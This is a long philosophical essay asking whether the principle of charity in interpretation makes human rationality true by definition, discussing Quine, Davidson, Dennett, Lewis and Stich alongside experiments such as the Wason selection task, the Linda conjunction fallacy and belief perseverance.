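# Does interpreting people charitably make human rationality true by definition?

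## What charity in interpretation is, and what the objection says

The principle of charity tells us to interpret other people as largely rational and largely right, and to suspect our own interpretation first when it turns their words into nonsense. Philosophers developed it in the second half of the twentieth century to explain content ascription, the practice of saying what a person believes, wants or means, as in "she believes that it is raining". Some of them went further and claimed that anyone who has beliefs must be rational to some degree, because of what "belief" means. This claim, called the rationality constraint, seems to conflict with many psychology experiments in which people appear to reason poorly in systematic ways. The philosopher Stephen Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, sided with the psychologists and objected that conceptual argument cannot settle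 in advance what their experiments will find.

A common mistake on a reasoning test illustrates what the two sides disagree about. In *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, Ludwig describes a version of the selection task, which comes from the work of the psychologists P. C. Wason and P. N. Johnson-Laird. Four cards show E, C, 5 and 4, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People taking the test must turn over as few cards as possible to find out whether every card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. Only a vowel paired with an even number breaks this rule, so the right answer is E and 4, but many students turn over E and 5.

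Such a student may have reasoned badly, since she turned over the 5, though nothing on its back could break the rule, and overlooked the 4, which might break it. Or she may have understood the rule differently. People often convey more than their words literally mean. In Ludwig's example, a card shark says that a card with a certain mark on the back is an ace, and thereby implies that all the aces have the mark. If the student heard the rule as running in both directions, she had good reason to turn over the 5. Her answer is still wrong, because a two-way rule could fail at any of the four cards and she should have turned over all of them. An interpreter who prefers this kinder description therefore has to add, as Ludwig does, that her attention slipped.

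### Why behaviour leaves the choice open

The experimenter could ask her what she took the rule to mean, but would then have to interpret her reply too. The philosopher Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, gives an everyday example of this difficulty. A ketch sails past, and a companion admires the "handsome yawl" (both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place on each). Either he has mistaken one kind of boat for the other, or he uses the word "yawl" for what most sailors call a ketch. His accepting the sentence as true depends on both what he believes and what he means, so an interpreter who changes her guess about one can still fit his behaviour by changing her guess about the other. Guesses about belief and desire can be adjusted against each other in the same way. A driver who presses the brake may know which pedal it is and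 want to stop, or he may mistake it for the accelerator and want to speed up.

More observation rules out some interpretations, but it doesn't always leave only one. In the case of the yawl, good eyesight and a clear view make a difference in vocabulary the more likely explanation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a case from Davidson in which observation doesn't settle the question. A speaker regularly applies "blue" to emeralds and other things that most people would call green. She may mean green by "blue" and be right about emeralds, or mean blue and be wrong about them. Davidson held that nothing in the world makes one interpretation correct rather than the other, provided the interpreter uses the chosen one consistently.

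So an interpreter who starts from nothing needs to know a speaker's beliefs to work out what her words mean, and what her words mean to work out her beliefs. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe charity as a method for holding one of these factors steady while studying the other. Suppose a speaker accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby and rejects it otherwise. If the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs about the weather are true, he can conclude that the sentence means that it is raining. Without that assumption, the sentence could instead mean that it is dry, and the speaker could be wrong about the weather every time.

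### Quine, Davidson, Dennett and Lewis

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a translator who knows nothing of the local language and can observe only which sentences people assent to or dissent from, and in what circumstances. They assent to "Gavagai" when a rabbit runs by, so she writes down "Lo, a rabbit". "Lo, an undetached rabbit part" would fit the observations equally well, since the parts are present whenever the rabbit is, and Quine concluded that no fact makes one of these translations the correct one. Charity is a maxim of method for the translator. If a translation has people asserting something startlingly false, the apparent error is "likely to turn on hidden differences of language". The maxim applies most strongly to logic. Gibson (2010) explains in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity* that Quine's translator identifies the word for "not" as the expression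 that turns sentences people accept into sentences they reject. If her translation then has them affirming and denying the same thing, she has probably picked the wrong word.

Davidson, who had been Quine's student, made the principle stronger and gave it a larger role. His interpreter begins with the sentences that a speaker holds true and the circumstances in which he holds them true. As far as she can, she assigns each sentence truth conditions that, in her own opinion, obtain when he accepts it. She departs from this policy where simplicity, his upbringing or an explicable mistake gives her reason to. Her finished theory must use a finite stock of rules to yield, for every sentence *s* of his language, a statement of the form "*s* is true in his language if and only if *p*". The abstract of Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) states that the theory has to deliver meanings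 and beliefs together, since detailed knowledge of the speaker's beliefs cannot be part of the evidence. Davidson thought charity was indispensable, because the interpreter cannot identify anything as the speaker's mistake until she has matched most of his sentences with truths.

In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) treats interpretation as a strategy for predicting the behaviour of people, animals and chess computers. One can predict what a thing will do from its physics, or from what its designer built it to do. When neither is practical, one can take what Dennett calls the intentional stance and treat the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward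 where necessary. False beliefs need a special history, made up mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool rightly believes that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. On Dennett's account, to be a believer just is to be a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, stresses that on this account two robots running quite different programs can have all the same beliefs, because the beliefs are devices for prediction and need not match anything inside the robots.

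David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives the interpreter every physical fact about a man named Karl and asks how those facts fix what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis separates two principles that others combine. His Principle of Charity says that Karl should believe and desire what he ought to. Its improved form allows for Karl's history by requiring that a single method of learning from experience would lead roughly to our beliefs given our evidence, and roughly to Karl's beliefs given his. It therefore ascribes to Karl the errors that we would have made in his position. The Rationalization Principle says that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. In decision-theoretic terms, his actual behaviour should have the highest expected utility of the options open to him, where an option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its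 possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable he takes it to be. Four more principles connect these attitudes to his language. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, conceded that he had put the problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only one of his kind.

### Truth and coherence, method and definition

Charity about truth and charity about coherence are different demands, which Davidson later called correspondence and coherence. Someone whom a demon deceives about everything around him may reason perfectly from the false appearances, so that his beliefs are coherent but mostly untrue. The student with the cards is the opposite case. She has no false beliefs about which letters and numbers she can see, and the doubt is about what she infers from them. The driver with his foot on the brake can illustrate both demands. Charity about truth counts against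 interpreting him as having confused the pedals, and charity about coherence counts against interpreting him as wanting to speed up, knowing which pedal is the brake, and pressing it anyway.

The grounds for the two demands differ as well. Ludwig thinks that reflection on what it takes to be an agent supports the demand for coherence, because the more incoherent a creature's supposed attitudes are, the less clear it is that the creature has attitudes at all. He is more doubtful about the demand for truth. Davidson argues for it from the idea that language is by nature a means of communication. Ludwig replies that this shows only that speakers with similar beliefs and powers of expression can understand each other, whereas Davidson needs the stronger claim that any possible interpreter could interpret any speaker in any circumstances. Of the two demands, the psychology of reasoning challenges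 the one for coherence.

A more important question is what sort of rule charity is. Gibson distinguishes three readings of Quine. Charity might be a convenience, because a translation that makes the locals agree with us is easier to work with. It might be a rule of thumb that a wildly uncharitable translation is probably mistaken. Or it might be constitutive, meaning that it is part of what it is to have beliefs. Gibson hesitantly favors the constitutive reading, although the word "likely" in Quine's maxim sounds more like a rule of thumb.

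If charity is only a rule of thumb for interpreters, evidence can overrule it. Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, treats it this way, as a device for making a first, provisional translation, precisely so that social scientists can later describe people as irrational. The objection arises only if charity is constitutive, meaning that it is part of what belief is. An interpretation that gives someone a thoroughly irrational pattern of beliefs would then fail to interpret her as a believer at all, so no evidence could show that she has such a pattern of beliefs.

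### The objection

The objection also needs a standard of good reasoning. Most of the psychologists concerned assume what philosophers call the standard picture, on which good reasoning follows logic, probability theory and decision theory. Logic requires the student to see that a vowel behind the 4 would refute the rule. Under probability theory, no one should think a man more likely to be a Republican lawyer than to be a lawyer. Under decision theory, no one should prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Ludwig gives the usual reason. If someone with these preferences holds C and will pay a penny for each improvement, she will buy B, then A, then C again, and end up with what she started with, but three pence poorer.

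With the standard picture in place, the objection runs as follows.

1. To ascribe beliefs to a person is to presuppose that she is rational.
2. To be rational is to reason in line with logic, probability theory and decision theory.
3. An experiment on reasoning examines how people get from some beliefs to others, so the experimenter has to ascribe beliefs to them, including beliefs about what the instructions meant.
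4. Suppose that the subjects, so described, depart from the norms systematically. By steps 1 and 2, either the experimenter has ascribed the wrong beliefs or the subjects have no beliefs.
5. If she has ascribed the wrong beliefs, she has not shown that anyone reasoned badly. If the subjects have no beliefs they did not reason at all, since to reason is to form beliefs.
6. Therefore no experiment could find a believer who is systematically irrational.
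7. But how well people reason is a question of fact, and experiments should be able to answer it either way. So something in the first two steps is wrong.

Stich attributes the reasoning up to step 6 to Dennett and says the error is in step 1. A defender of the constraint will accept step 6 but deny that it is a problem, since nobody expects a survey to find a married bachelor either.

Stich notes that step 6 implies only that people are rational *if they have beliefs at all*, and nothing in the argument guarantees that they do. Lewis similarly separates the definitional content of our everyday theory of persons from its empirical content. By definition, whatever beliefs Karl has more or less conform to the principles, but Karl "might have no beliefs". That nearly all human beings do have beliefs is an empirical claim, though a very well confirmed one. Strictly, then, charity does not make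 *human* rationality true by definition. But this qualification helps little, because nobody who listens to the student defend her choice of cards will decide that she has no beliefs. Once the experimenter grants that she has them, it follows from step 6 that she is rational, whichever cards she turned over.

How much trouble this causes depends on how much rationality step 1 demands. In an earlier passage that Stich quotes, Dennett says that intentional explanation cannot accommodate anything less than optimal design, so a person who contradicts himself cannot be coherently described in terms of belief. On that version, even one wrong card is a problem. Ludwig requires only that a person's attitudes fall into *largely* rational patterns. He points out that we can see the student's mistake only because so much else about her makes sense: she read the cards, understood that she was to choose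 among them, and tried to do as she was asked. This weaker constraint rules out only someone whose attitudes fail to fit together nearly everywhere, and a card test would not find such a person.

Defenders can also block step 4 by accepting that the error happened but denying that it reveals how the person reasons. They borrow the distinction between competence and performance from linguistics. Competence is the set of rules that a person has internalised, and performance is what she does when she is tired, distracted or short of memory. A fluent speaker who loses track of a long sentence and ends it ungrammatically still knows her language. Similarly, the student may have the right rules for "if" but have failed to apply them to the 4. Ludwig supports this explanation by pointing out that people understand the mistake when someone explains it to them. Stich agrees that errors of performance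 occur, but he sees no reason why everyone should have internalised the same rules of reasoning, or good ones, when people plainly differ in the grammars they have internalised. If a defender attributes every error to performance, even one that a person keeps making and insists is correct, the distinction protects the claim that humans are rational from evidence as thoroughly as the definition did.

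## Laboratory studies of reasoning errors and the charitable rereadings of them

Some people in reasoning experiments keep making a mistake and insist that their answer is correct. A defender of the rationality constraint can still offer a charitable rereading: these people understood the question differently and answered well the question they had in mind. Some of these rereadings have testable consequences, which psychologists have spent decades checking.

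### The selection task

The card test with E, C, 5 and 4 is one version of a problem that Peter Wason first published in 1966. Stich describes another version, in which a mask covered half of each card. Cards (a) and (b) showed only their left halves, with a circle on (a) and none on (b). Cards (c) and (d) showed only their right halves, with a circle on (c) and none on (d). Wason and Johnson-Laird asked people which hidden halves they had to see to decide whether it was true of these cards that if there was a circle on the left, there was a circle on the right. Five of 128 students got it right. The most common wrong answers were (a) and (c) together, and (a) alone.

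The right answer is (a) and (d), which correspond to E and 4 in the other version, since only those two cards could have a circle on the left and none on the right. The experimenters asked some of the people who had chosen only (a) to unmask both cards, and each mask turned out to cover a circle. Many agreed that (d) made the rule false but still insisted that they had needed to see only (a).

People do much better on some versions. When the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a 5d (five old pence) stamp, 22 of 24 people chose correctly. This may be because nobody takes the rule to mean that an envelope with a 5d stamp must also be sealed, since everyone knows that an unsealed letter may carry too much postage. Samuels, Stich and Faucher (1999) are less confident of a simple explanation. In *Reason and Rationality*, they call the results across the many versions bewildering, because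 no obvious feature separates the easy ones from the hard ones. Some evolutionary psychologists think that people succeed where the problem resembles a social exchange, in which our ancestors would have needed to catch cheats, but this is disputed.

The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater suggested that the common answers are reasonable because people treat the task like a question about the world, and look for the evidence likely to tell them most about whether two features go together. Suppose the four cards come from a large pack in which 10% have a circle on the left and 20% have one on the right. If the rule holds, half of the cards with a right-hand circle also have a left-hand one. If the two sides are unrelated, only a tenth of them do. Unmasking (c) is therefore quite informative. Unmasking (d) would never reveal a circle if the rule holds, and would reveal one only a tenth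 of the time if the sides are unrelated, so there will usually be no circle in either case. For someone who starts out undecided between the two possibilities, the expected gain in information is about 0.61 bits from (a), 0.15 from (c), 0.05 from (d) and 0.01 from (b), where one bit is the information needed to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. People who choose (a), or (a) and (c), are therefore choosing the most informative cards.

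This rereading can be tested. If most cards in the pack had circles on both sides, (d) would become much more informative than (c), and people who knew this should choose it more often. But it fits the wording of the masked-card version badly. Wason and Johnson-Laird asked about "these cards", not a larger pack, and asked which ones it was absolutely essential to see. A student who had just watched (d) refute the rule might say that it had seemed unlikely to be informative, but she had not been asked to choose cards by how informative they were likely to be.

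### The conjunction fallacy

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to read about a woman named Linda and rank eight statements about her by probability. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The statements included "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". Samuels and colleagues report that 89% of people with no training in statistics ranked the second statement above the first, as did 85% of a group of graduate students in decision science at Stanford's business school.

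The probability that A and B are both true equals the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. The second factor cannot exceed one, so the conjunction can never be more probable than A alone. Linda therefore cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman explained the mistake by what they called the representativeness heuristic, a rule of thumb by which people judge how likely someone is to belong to a group by how much she resembles its typical members. Linda resembles a feminist much more than she resembles a bank teller.

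One rereading is that people take "bank teller", when it appears next to "feminist bank teller", to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist. Probability theory allows that to be less probable than "feminist bank teller". Tversky and Kahneman tested this rereading by showing each person only one of the two statements, among others, so that nobody could contrast them. Collins's *Debating the conjunction fallacy* reports that, among 86 people, the feminist bank teller still had an average rank of 3.3 against 4.4 for the bank teller, where 1 was the most probable. Tversky and Kahneman also used separate groups in a study with a profile of a man who seemed likely to be a Republican and unlikely to be a lawyer. One group gave "Republican lawyer" a higher probability than the other gave "lawyer".

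Using separate groups has a drawback, though. Each person makes only one of the two judgments, so no individual contradicts herself, and the violation appears only when the groups are compared. In the original Linda experiment each person made both judgments, but the charitable rereading could explain their answers. Neither design is conclusive alone, but together they make it hard to attribute the whole effect to the contrast.

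Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer suggested instead that people don't understand "probability" and "and" as the experimenters do. In everyday speech, a probable story may simply be a believable one. The description of Linda also encourages this reading, because it is useless for answering the mathematical question. Whatever Linda is like, she is at least as likely to be a bank teller as a feminist bank teller. A cooperative listener could reasonably suppose that the experimenter is asking which statement fits the description.

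This argument works less well where there is no description to make sense of. Stich's example in *Is Man a Rational Animal?* is a questionnaire that Tversky and Kahneman gave to 93 people a month after Ronald Reagan's election as president. Respondents judged only how probable various policies were in the coming year, and 68% thought it more probable that Reagan would support unwed mothers *and* cut aid to local government than that he would support unwed mothers. But a defender can return to the contrast between the two statements and say that people took the shorter one to exclude the cut in aid.

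Another way to test the rereading is to drop the word "probable" and ask how many people fit a category. Kahneman and Hertwig, who expected different results, ran such experiments together in 2001, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They asked how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, or how many are "bank tellers and feminists". Hertwig suspected that people might take this to include anyone who is either, much as "friends and colleagues" can include friends who are not colleagues, so they also tried "bank tellers and are feminists", which is harder to read that way. The experiments also used a second character, James, who had a bohemian childhood and seemed more like an artist than a Republican.

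Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the study with 1,032 people recruited online and registered their predictions in advance. Each person answered only one form of the question about each character. The average answers, out of 100, were as follows.

| Question | 2001, experiment 1 | 2001, experiment 2 | 2001, experiment 3 | 2021 replication |
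|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linda: bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Linda: bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Linda: bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |
| James: Republicans | 28.9 | 19.8 | 12.7 | 18.4 |
| James: Republicans and artists | 33.1 | 42.7 | 22.9 | 15.2 |
| James: Republicans and are artists | 32.0 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 15.6 |

Hertwig's best result came from the second experiment, where adding "are" removed the effect for both characters, as one would expect if people had misunderstood "and". Chandrashekar and colleagues found no such change in their replication, although, like that experiment, it left out the unrelated filler questions used in the other two. For Linda, people gave a number about twice as high for the conjunction as for bank tellers, with or without "are". For James there was no conjunction effect, so his case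 could not test the wording.

The failure with James counts against the idea that people always make this mistake, but it fits the representativeness heuristic fairly well. On average, participants estimated that 58 of 100 people like Linda were feminists, but that only 36 of 100 people like James were artists. They also found it less surprising for James to be a Republican than for Linda to be a bank teller. If resemblance drives the judgment, a weaker resemblance should produce a weaker effect. However, Chandrashekar and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and testing it would require an experiment that deliberately varies the resemblance. FORRT's replication register entry for the 2001 study, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, lists no other replication and records the outcome as mixed.

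The replication also found inconsistent estimates in questions that involve no conjunction. Chandrashekar and colleagues asked the same people what percentage of Americans are bank tellers, and then asked separately about women and men. The average answers were 8.6% for everyone, 21.5% for women and 9.9% for men. Since about half the population is female, the figure for everyone should have been close to 16%. Chandrashekar and colleagues allow that some people may have misunderstood the questions, but reinterpreting "and" cannot explain this inconsistency.

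Bets avoid the disputed words in another way, since people can try to win without having to interpret "probable" or "and". Tversky and Kahneman had students bet, some of them for real money, on sequences of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Most preferred to bet on green-red-green-red-red-red rather than on red-green-red-red-red. Yet the longer sequence contains the shorter one, so anyone who won with the longer would also have won with the shorter. A defender would have to say that the students overlooked this overlap, which describes the mistake more kindly but doesn't remove it.

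*Probability errors in adults’ and children’s decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2025) studies these errors in children as well as adults.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and their colleagues studied a different kind of mistake in a 1975 experiment that Stich describes. They asked people to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones and gave them feedback as they worked. The feedback didn't depend on performance, because the experimenters had decided beforehand who would hear that they were doing much better than average, about average, or much worse.

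Afterwards the experimenters told everyone the feedback had been false and showed them the instruction sheet that had assigned them to a group. They then asked people, supposedly for another reason, to estimate how well they had really done and how well they would do on similar tasks. People who had been told they were doing well still gave themselves much higher estimates than the average group did, and people who had been told they were doing badly gave themselves lower ones. Psychologists have since found the same effect in many variations of the experiment, some outside the laboratory.

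The norm here is that a belief should weaken when a person loses her reason for holding it. If someone thought she was good at the task only because of the feedback, then once she knows the feedback was false, she should return to whatever she would have thought without it.

A charitable interpreter might suppose that people didn't believe the second announcement, since an experimenter who admits to one lie may well be lying again. Showing people the instruction sheet makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. A better rereading is that they had acquired other reasons for their belief in the meantime. A woman who hears that she is good at spotting fake notes may recall that friends confide in her. That is still true after the debriefing, so her belief rests on evidence that nobody has discredited.

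That makes her more reasonable, but not entirely so. She looked for signs of insight because of a false report, and with a different report she might have remembered the times she misjudged people. She ought to allow for this. Researchers could test this rereading by giving some people no time before the debriefing to think about why they had done well or badly. If the lingering confidence comes from reasons people find for themselves, this group should have less of it.

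### Frequencies and the "rationality wars"

People also do much better on another well-known problem when its percentages are changed into counts. Researchers told staff and students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test with a "false positive rate of 5%", then asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the disease. Of a thousand people, one is ill and about fifty healthy people also test positive, so the answer is about one in 51, or 2%. Just 18% gave an answer close to that, and 45% said 95%. When the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rewrote the problem using numbers of people, 76% of their subjects answered it correctly.

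Cosmides, Tooby and Gigerenzer explain this by evolution. Our ancestors encountered events one at a time and could count them, but nobody gave them percentages, so we should expect the mind to handle counts better. The original question was also ambiguous. Someone who takes a "false positive rate of 5%" to mean that 5% of positive results are false has good reason to answer 95%. The rewritten version removes this ambiguity by stating how many healthy people test positive. Part of the improvement may therefore come from clearer wording, although Cosmides and Tooby found that the largest effect came from asking for the answer as a frequency.

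Results like this one started a dispute, known as the rationality wars, between evolutionary psychologists and Kahneman, Tversky and others in the "heuristics and biases" tradition. Some in the heuristics tradition wrote as if untrained people had only faulty rules of thumb for dealing with chance, while some evolutionary psychologists wrote as if the errors had disappeared. In *Ending the Rationality Wars*, Samuels, Stich and Bishop (2002) argue that most of this was rhetoric, because the two sides' more careful claims are compatible. Heuristics researchers, when careful, claim that people's judgments about probability *often* break the rules, and that rules of thumb explain many of these failures. Careful evolutionary psychologists claim that people's judgments often follow the rules, and that evolved mechanisms explain many of these successes.

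Samuels and colleagues point out that the evolutionary psychologists' own position depends on people making real errors. Cosmides and Tooby say that good statistical reasoning reappears when a problem is put in terms of frequencies, and Gigerenzer teaches doctors to convert percentages into frequencies so that they will make better diagnoses. Neither makes sense if people were already reasoning well because, as Samuels and colleagues put it, "If it ain't broken you can't fix it." And if the mechanism that handles frequencies cannot handle percentages, then something else in the mind, quite possibly one of Kahneman and Tversky's rules of thumb, must be producing the wrong answers to problems stated in percentages.

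Samuels and colleagues test this diagnosis against several ways of evaluating rationality. One can assess either people's judgments or the mechanisms that produce them, and can do so by any of four standards: the standard picture, accuracy in the environments where people now live, accuracy in the environments where the mechanism evolved, or whether anything could do better under the same constraints. They find no real disagreement about how rational people are under any of the eight combinations.

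However, the argument from improvement has a gap. People may do better on the rewritten problem because they now understand what the experimenter is asking, in which case the rewriting has fixed the question and not their reasoning. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reread the Linda problem this way, and anyone who accepts their reading does disagree with Kahneman about whether people made a mistake. The argument is stronger in the case of the doctors. A doctor who tells a patient that she is almost certainly ill, when the chance is 2%, has made a mistake about the patient, however the test's manufacturer phrased the error rate. *Rationality wars*, a more recent article, treats the dispute as one about how to define rationality, with Kahneman measuring people against logic and Gigerenzer asking how well their methods suit their environment. On that account, too, there is more to argue about than Samuels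 and colleagues suggest, because people who agree about every result may still disagree about what to call an error.

### How charitable an experimenter should be

The philosopher Paul Thagard and the psychologist Richard Nisbett asked how strong a principle of charity scientists should adopt. Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, distinguish five grades:

1. Do not assume from the outset that people are irrational.
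2. Do not favor the interpretation that they are irrational before looking at the evidence.
3. Judge people irrational only with an empirically supported account of what they are doing when they break the norms.
4. Judge them irrational only on overwhelming evidence.
5. Never interpret them as irrational.

They defend the third. The first two are too weak to guide anyone, and the last two, in their view, prevent researchers from discovering how people reason. An interpreter may know a language so well that she has better evidence for her translation than for the assumption that its speakers never contradict themselves. Their example is Hegel, who wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. He used the ordinary German words for "and" and "not", and he meant to challenge the principle that contradictions are false, so a translation that removed the contradiction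 would misrepresent him.

Thagard and Nisbett also object that training improves students' statistical reasoning, which is hard to explain if the students had nothing to learn. For similar reasons, they reject the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's argument that reasoning errors are always failures of performance. They think the political motive for charity is mistaken too, because people who assume that everyone reasons well will tend to attribute disagreement to selfishness or bad faith, which is not much kinder than attributing it to a mistake.

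Under the third grade, whether an experimenter can call an answer mistaken depends on the experiment. The Linda answers can be called mistaken, since the representativeness heuristic describes what people are doing instead of applying probability theory, and researchers have evidence for it from other problems. In one of these, Kahneman and Tversky told people that a group contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, or the reverse. People used the proportions correctly when they had no description of a man picked at random. When they were given a description that suggested neither profession, they ignored the proportions and put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%. The selection task is harder to judge, because psychologists disagree about what people are doing when they choose (a) and (c). Thagard and Nisbett were more tentative about economic decisions, where almost any choice might be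 reasonable given some desire the experimenter doesn't know about.

Rysiew (2008), in *Rationality Disputes*, goes further and argues that charity, properly understood, is compatible with these findings. A charitable interpreter avoids attributing errors that she cannot explain, and errors that come from relying on a rule of thumb that usually works are easy to explain. On this view, an experimenter can accept the principle of charity and still conclude that 89% of the people who read about Linda made a mistake.

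The experiments can therefore decide between particular interpretations, provided that the charitable one has testable consequences of its own. Hertwig's suggestion about "and" implied that "and are" should lower people's estimates, which happened in one experiment in 2001 but not in the larger replication. Thagard and Nisbett found another charitable interpretation among critics of experiments on gambling, that people who bet badly want amusement or self-esteem more than money. This may be true of some gamblers, and an experimenter could look for independent signs of it. But if the only evidence that they wanted amusement is that they bet badly, the same interpretation would fit any bet, and we learn nothing about how they reason from the fact that it fits. When a testable rereading fails, a defender of the rationality constraint can always fall back on one whose only evidence is the behavior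 it explains. Whether she has any reason to do so depends on whether we must assume that people are rational in order to ascribe beliefs to them at all.

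## The argument that having beliefs requires being rational, and Stich's answer

Philosophers who hold that believers must be rational have an argument for this that doesn't rest on experiments. Stich calls it the conceptual argument and discusses it in the second chapter of *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). Solomon's (1994) review describes this part of the book as a development of Stich's 1985 paper, which attacked the claim that believers must be perfectly rational. In the book, Stich also considers two weaker claims and accepts the weaker of the two.

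### From translation to belief

The argument starts from Quine's point that a translation is probably wrong if it has people plainly contradicting themselves. It then extends this point to beliefs. We can report what a foreign sailor believes only in a sentence of our own, such as "a storm is coming". A report of his belief is therefore a kind of translation, and we should distrust it if it has him contradicting himself.

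So far this shows only that some reports are improbable. Davidson offers a reason to think there is a limit to how wrong a believer can be. Ludwig illustrates it with a woman who believes there is a gun in the desk drawer. We would say this of her only if we also took her to believe that guns fire bullets, desks are solid and drawers have space inside them. If she denied all of this, we would have no reason to think her belief was about a gun or a drawer. She can be wrong about what is in the drawer only because she is right about much else. Davidson also thought that we can recognise irrationality, which he called a "perturbation of reason", only in someone whose other thoughts mostly make sense.

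Suppose an irrational man sincerely says two things that contradict each other. We can tell him he can't mean what he is saying, which overrules the person who ought to know best what he thinks, or we can take him at his word and ascribe contradictory beliefs to him. Dennett thought neither choice gives us a "stable resting place", because we ascribe beliefs in order to predict what people will do. If a man is sheltering under a tree, we expect him to stay there while it rains, since he wants to keep dry and believes the tree will help. If he were just as likely to act against his beliefs and desires, knowing them would not help us predict what he would do.

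Defenders of the argument conclude from these three points that rationality is part of what it is to be a believer. But the points don't establish how much rationality a believer needs, or that predicting people requires assuming they are rational. An interpreter needs some way to rule out wild predictions, but she could do that with an accurate account of the mistakes people usually make.

### Perfect rationality

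A perfectly rational believer would never contradict himself and would believe everything that follows from his beliefs. Stich replies that we constantly ascribe beliefs to people who fall short of this. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change, Stich assumes that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he is a cheat or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents. Similarly, an astronaut might send his craft into a spin because he saw an asteroid through the window but forgot to allow for its gravity. In explaining the spin this way, we ascribe to him a belief that he failed to use, and nobody finds that paradoxical.

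In another of Stich's examples, Oscar is a safety engineer at a factory where there has been an explosion. Oscar's data logically implied an equation that any competent safety engineer would have recognised as a sign of danger. But nobody could have proved the implication at the time, because the proof depended on a theorem discovered six months after the accident. A perfectly rational engineer with Oscar's data would have believed the equation. Oscar didn't, and the board of inquiry has no reason to blame him or to doubt that he believed his data.

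Perfect rationality also seems the wrong requirement for desires. Stich imagines a man named Brown who collects spiders and spends his holiday looking for a rare one in the Nevada desert, although he dislikes hot weather. The spider is worth nothing, and Brown doesn't find it pretty. It would be odd to say that he *ought* to want it. If people had only the desires they ought to have, we would have to say that Brown doesn't want the spider.

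Dennett replies that he was trying to replace the everyday notion of belief with a clearer one that would preserve whatever was worth keeping, rather than describe the everyday notion exactly as it is. He compared this to the way mathematicians replaced the loose idea of a step-by-step procedure with the precise idea of what a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can compute.

Stich argues that this makes the claim about instability ambiguous. It is a tautology that no coherent description can give someone an irrational set of beliefs if "belief" has Dennett's new technical sense, but the claim is false if "belief" has its usual sense, since we can describe a man who has miscalculated his bank balance. Stich adds that the new notion would lose some things worth keeping. We could no longer describe people's errors of reasoning or how they learn to avoid them, and the hypotheses of psychologists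 who study reasoning would become incoherent.

Dennett also cites Quine's point about translation in his support. Stich accepts the point, but only for *obvious* contradictions. He compares Oscar with a more junior employee named Otto, whose job includes ordering everyone out of the building when a red light flashes. One day the light flashes and Otto does nothing. He cannot excuse himself by saying that he had memorised the instruction, was paying attention and saw the light, but it never occurred to him to order an evacuation. We would suspect that he had been asleep or had a sinister motive. Stich thinks Otto's story puzzles us because we can't imagine making such a mistake ourselves, an explanation that doesn't presuppose that believers are fully rational.

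Dennett also suggests that natural selection would make any evolved creature rational, but that is a separate argument, about how believers came to exist rather than what "belief" means.

### The fixed bridgehead

A weaker claim is that believers may fail at many inferences but must all accept a particular set. One plausible member is the inference from "it is cold and raining" to "it is raining". The philosopher Martin Hollis called such a set of true and rational beliefs a fixed bridgehead. An anthropologist who knows nothing of a language could begin by assuming that its speakers share these beliefs, and work out the rest from there.

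Stich rejects the bridgehead with an example from Christopher Cherniak, who held in *Minimal Rationality* (1981) that a believer must make some of the inferences open to her but need not make them all. Imagine people whose ranking of inferences from easiest to hardest is the reverse of ours. They see at a glance that the conclusion of a long proof follows from its premises, but they struggle to get from "it is cold and raining" to "it is raining". They fail at exactly the inferences we would have put in the bridgehead, yet they reason successfully about many other things, so they seem to have beliefs.

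Ludwig doubts that this story is coherent, for a reason that he and John Biro gave in *Are There More Than Minimal a Priori Limits on Irrationality?* (1994). The imagined people must understand the long proof using the same concepts as we do, or they would not be making the inference that we find hard. But someone who cannot see that "it is cold and raining" implies "it is raining" hasn't grasped the concept that we express with "and", so she can't understand a proof that uses it. Anyone who has our concepts must therefore be able to recognise the simple inferences that go with them.

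This is persuasive for "and", because having that concept is little more than being able to make such inferences. It is less persuasive for "if". Nearly all the students who took Wason and Johnson-Laird's test failed to infer which cards could refute a rule containing "if", but nobody concludes that they lacked the concept. Biro and Ludwig could answer that the inference isn't simple enough to be compulsory, or that the students could recognise it once someone explained it. But then they need a way to tell which inferences are simple enough, beyond checking which ones people get right.

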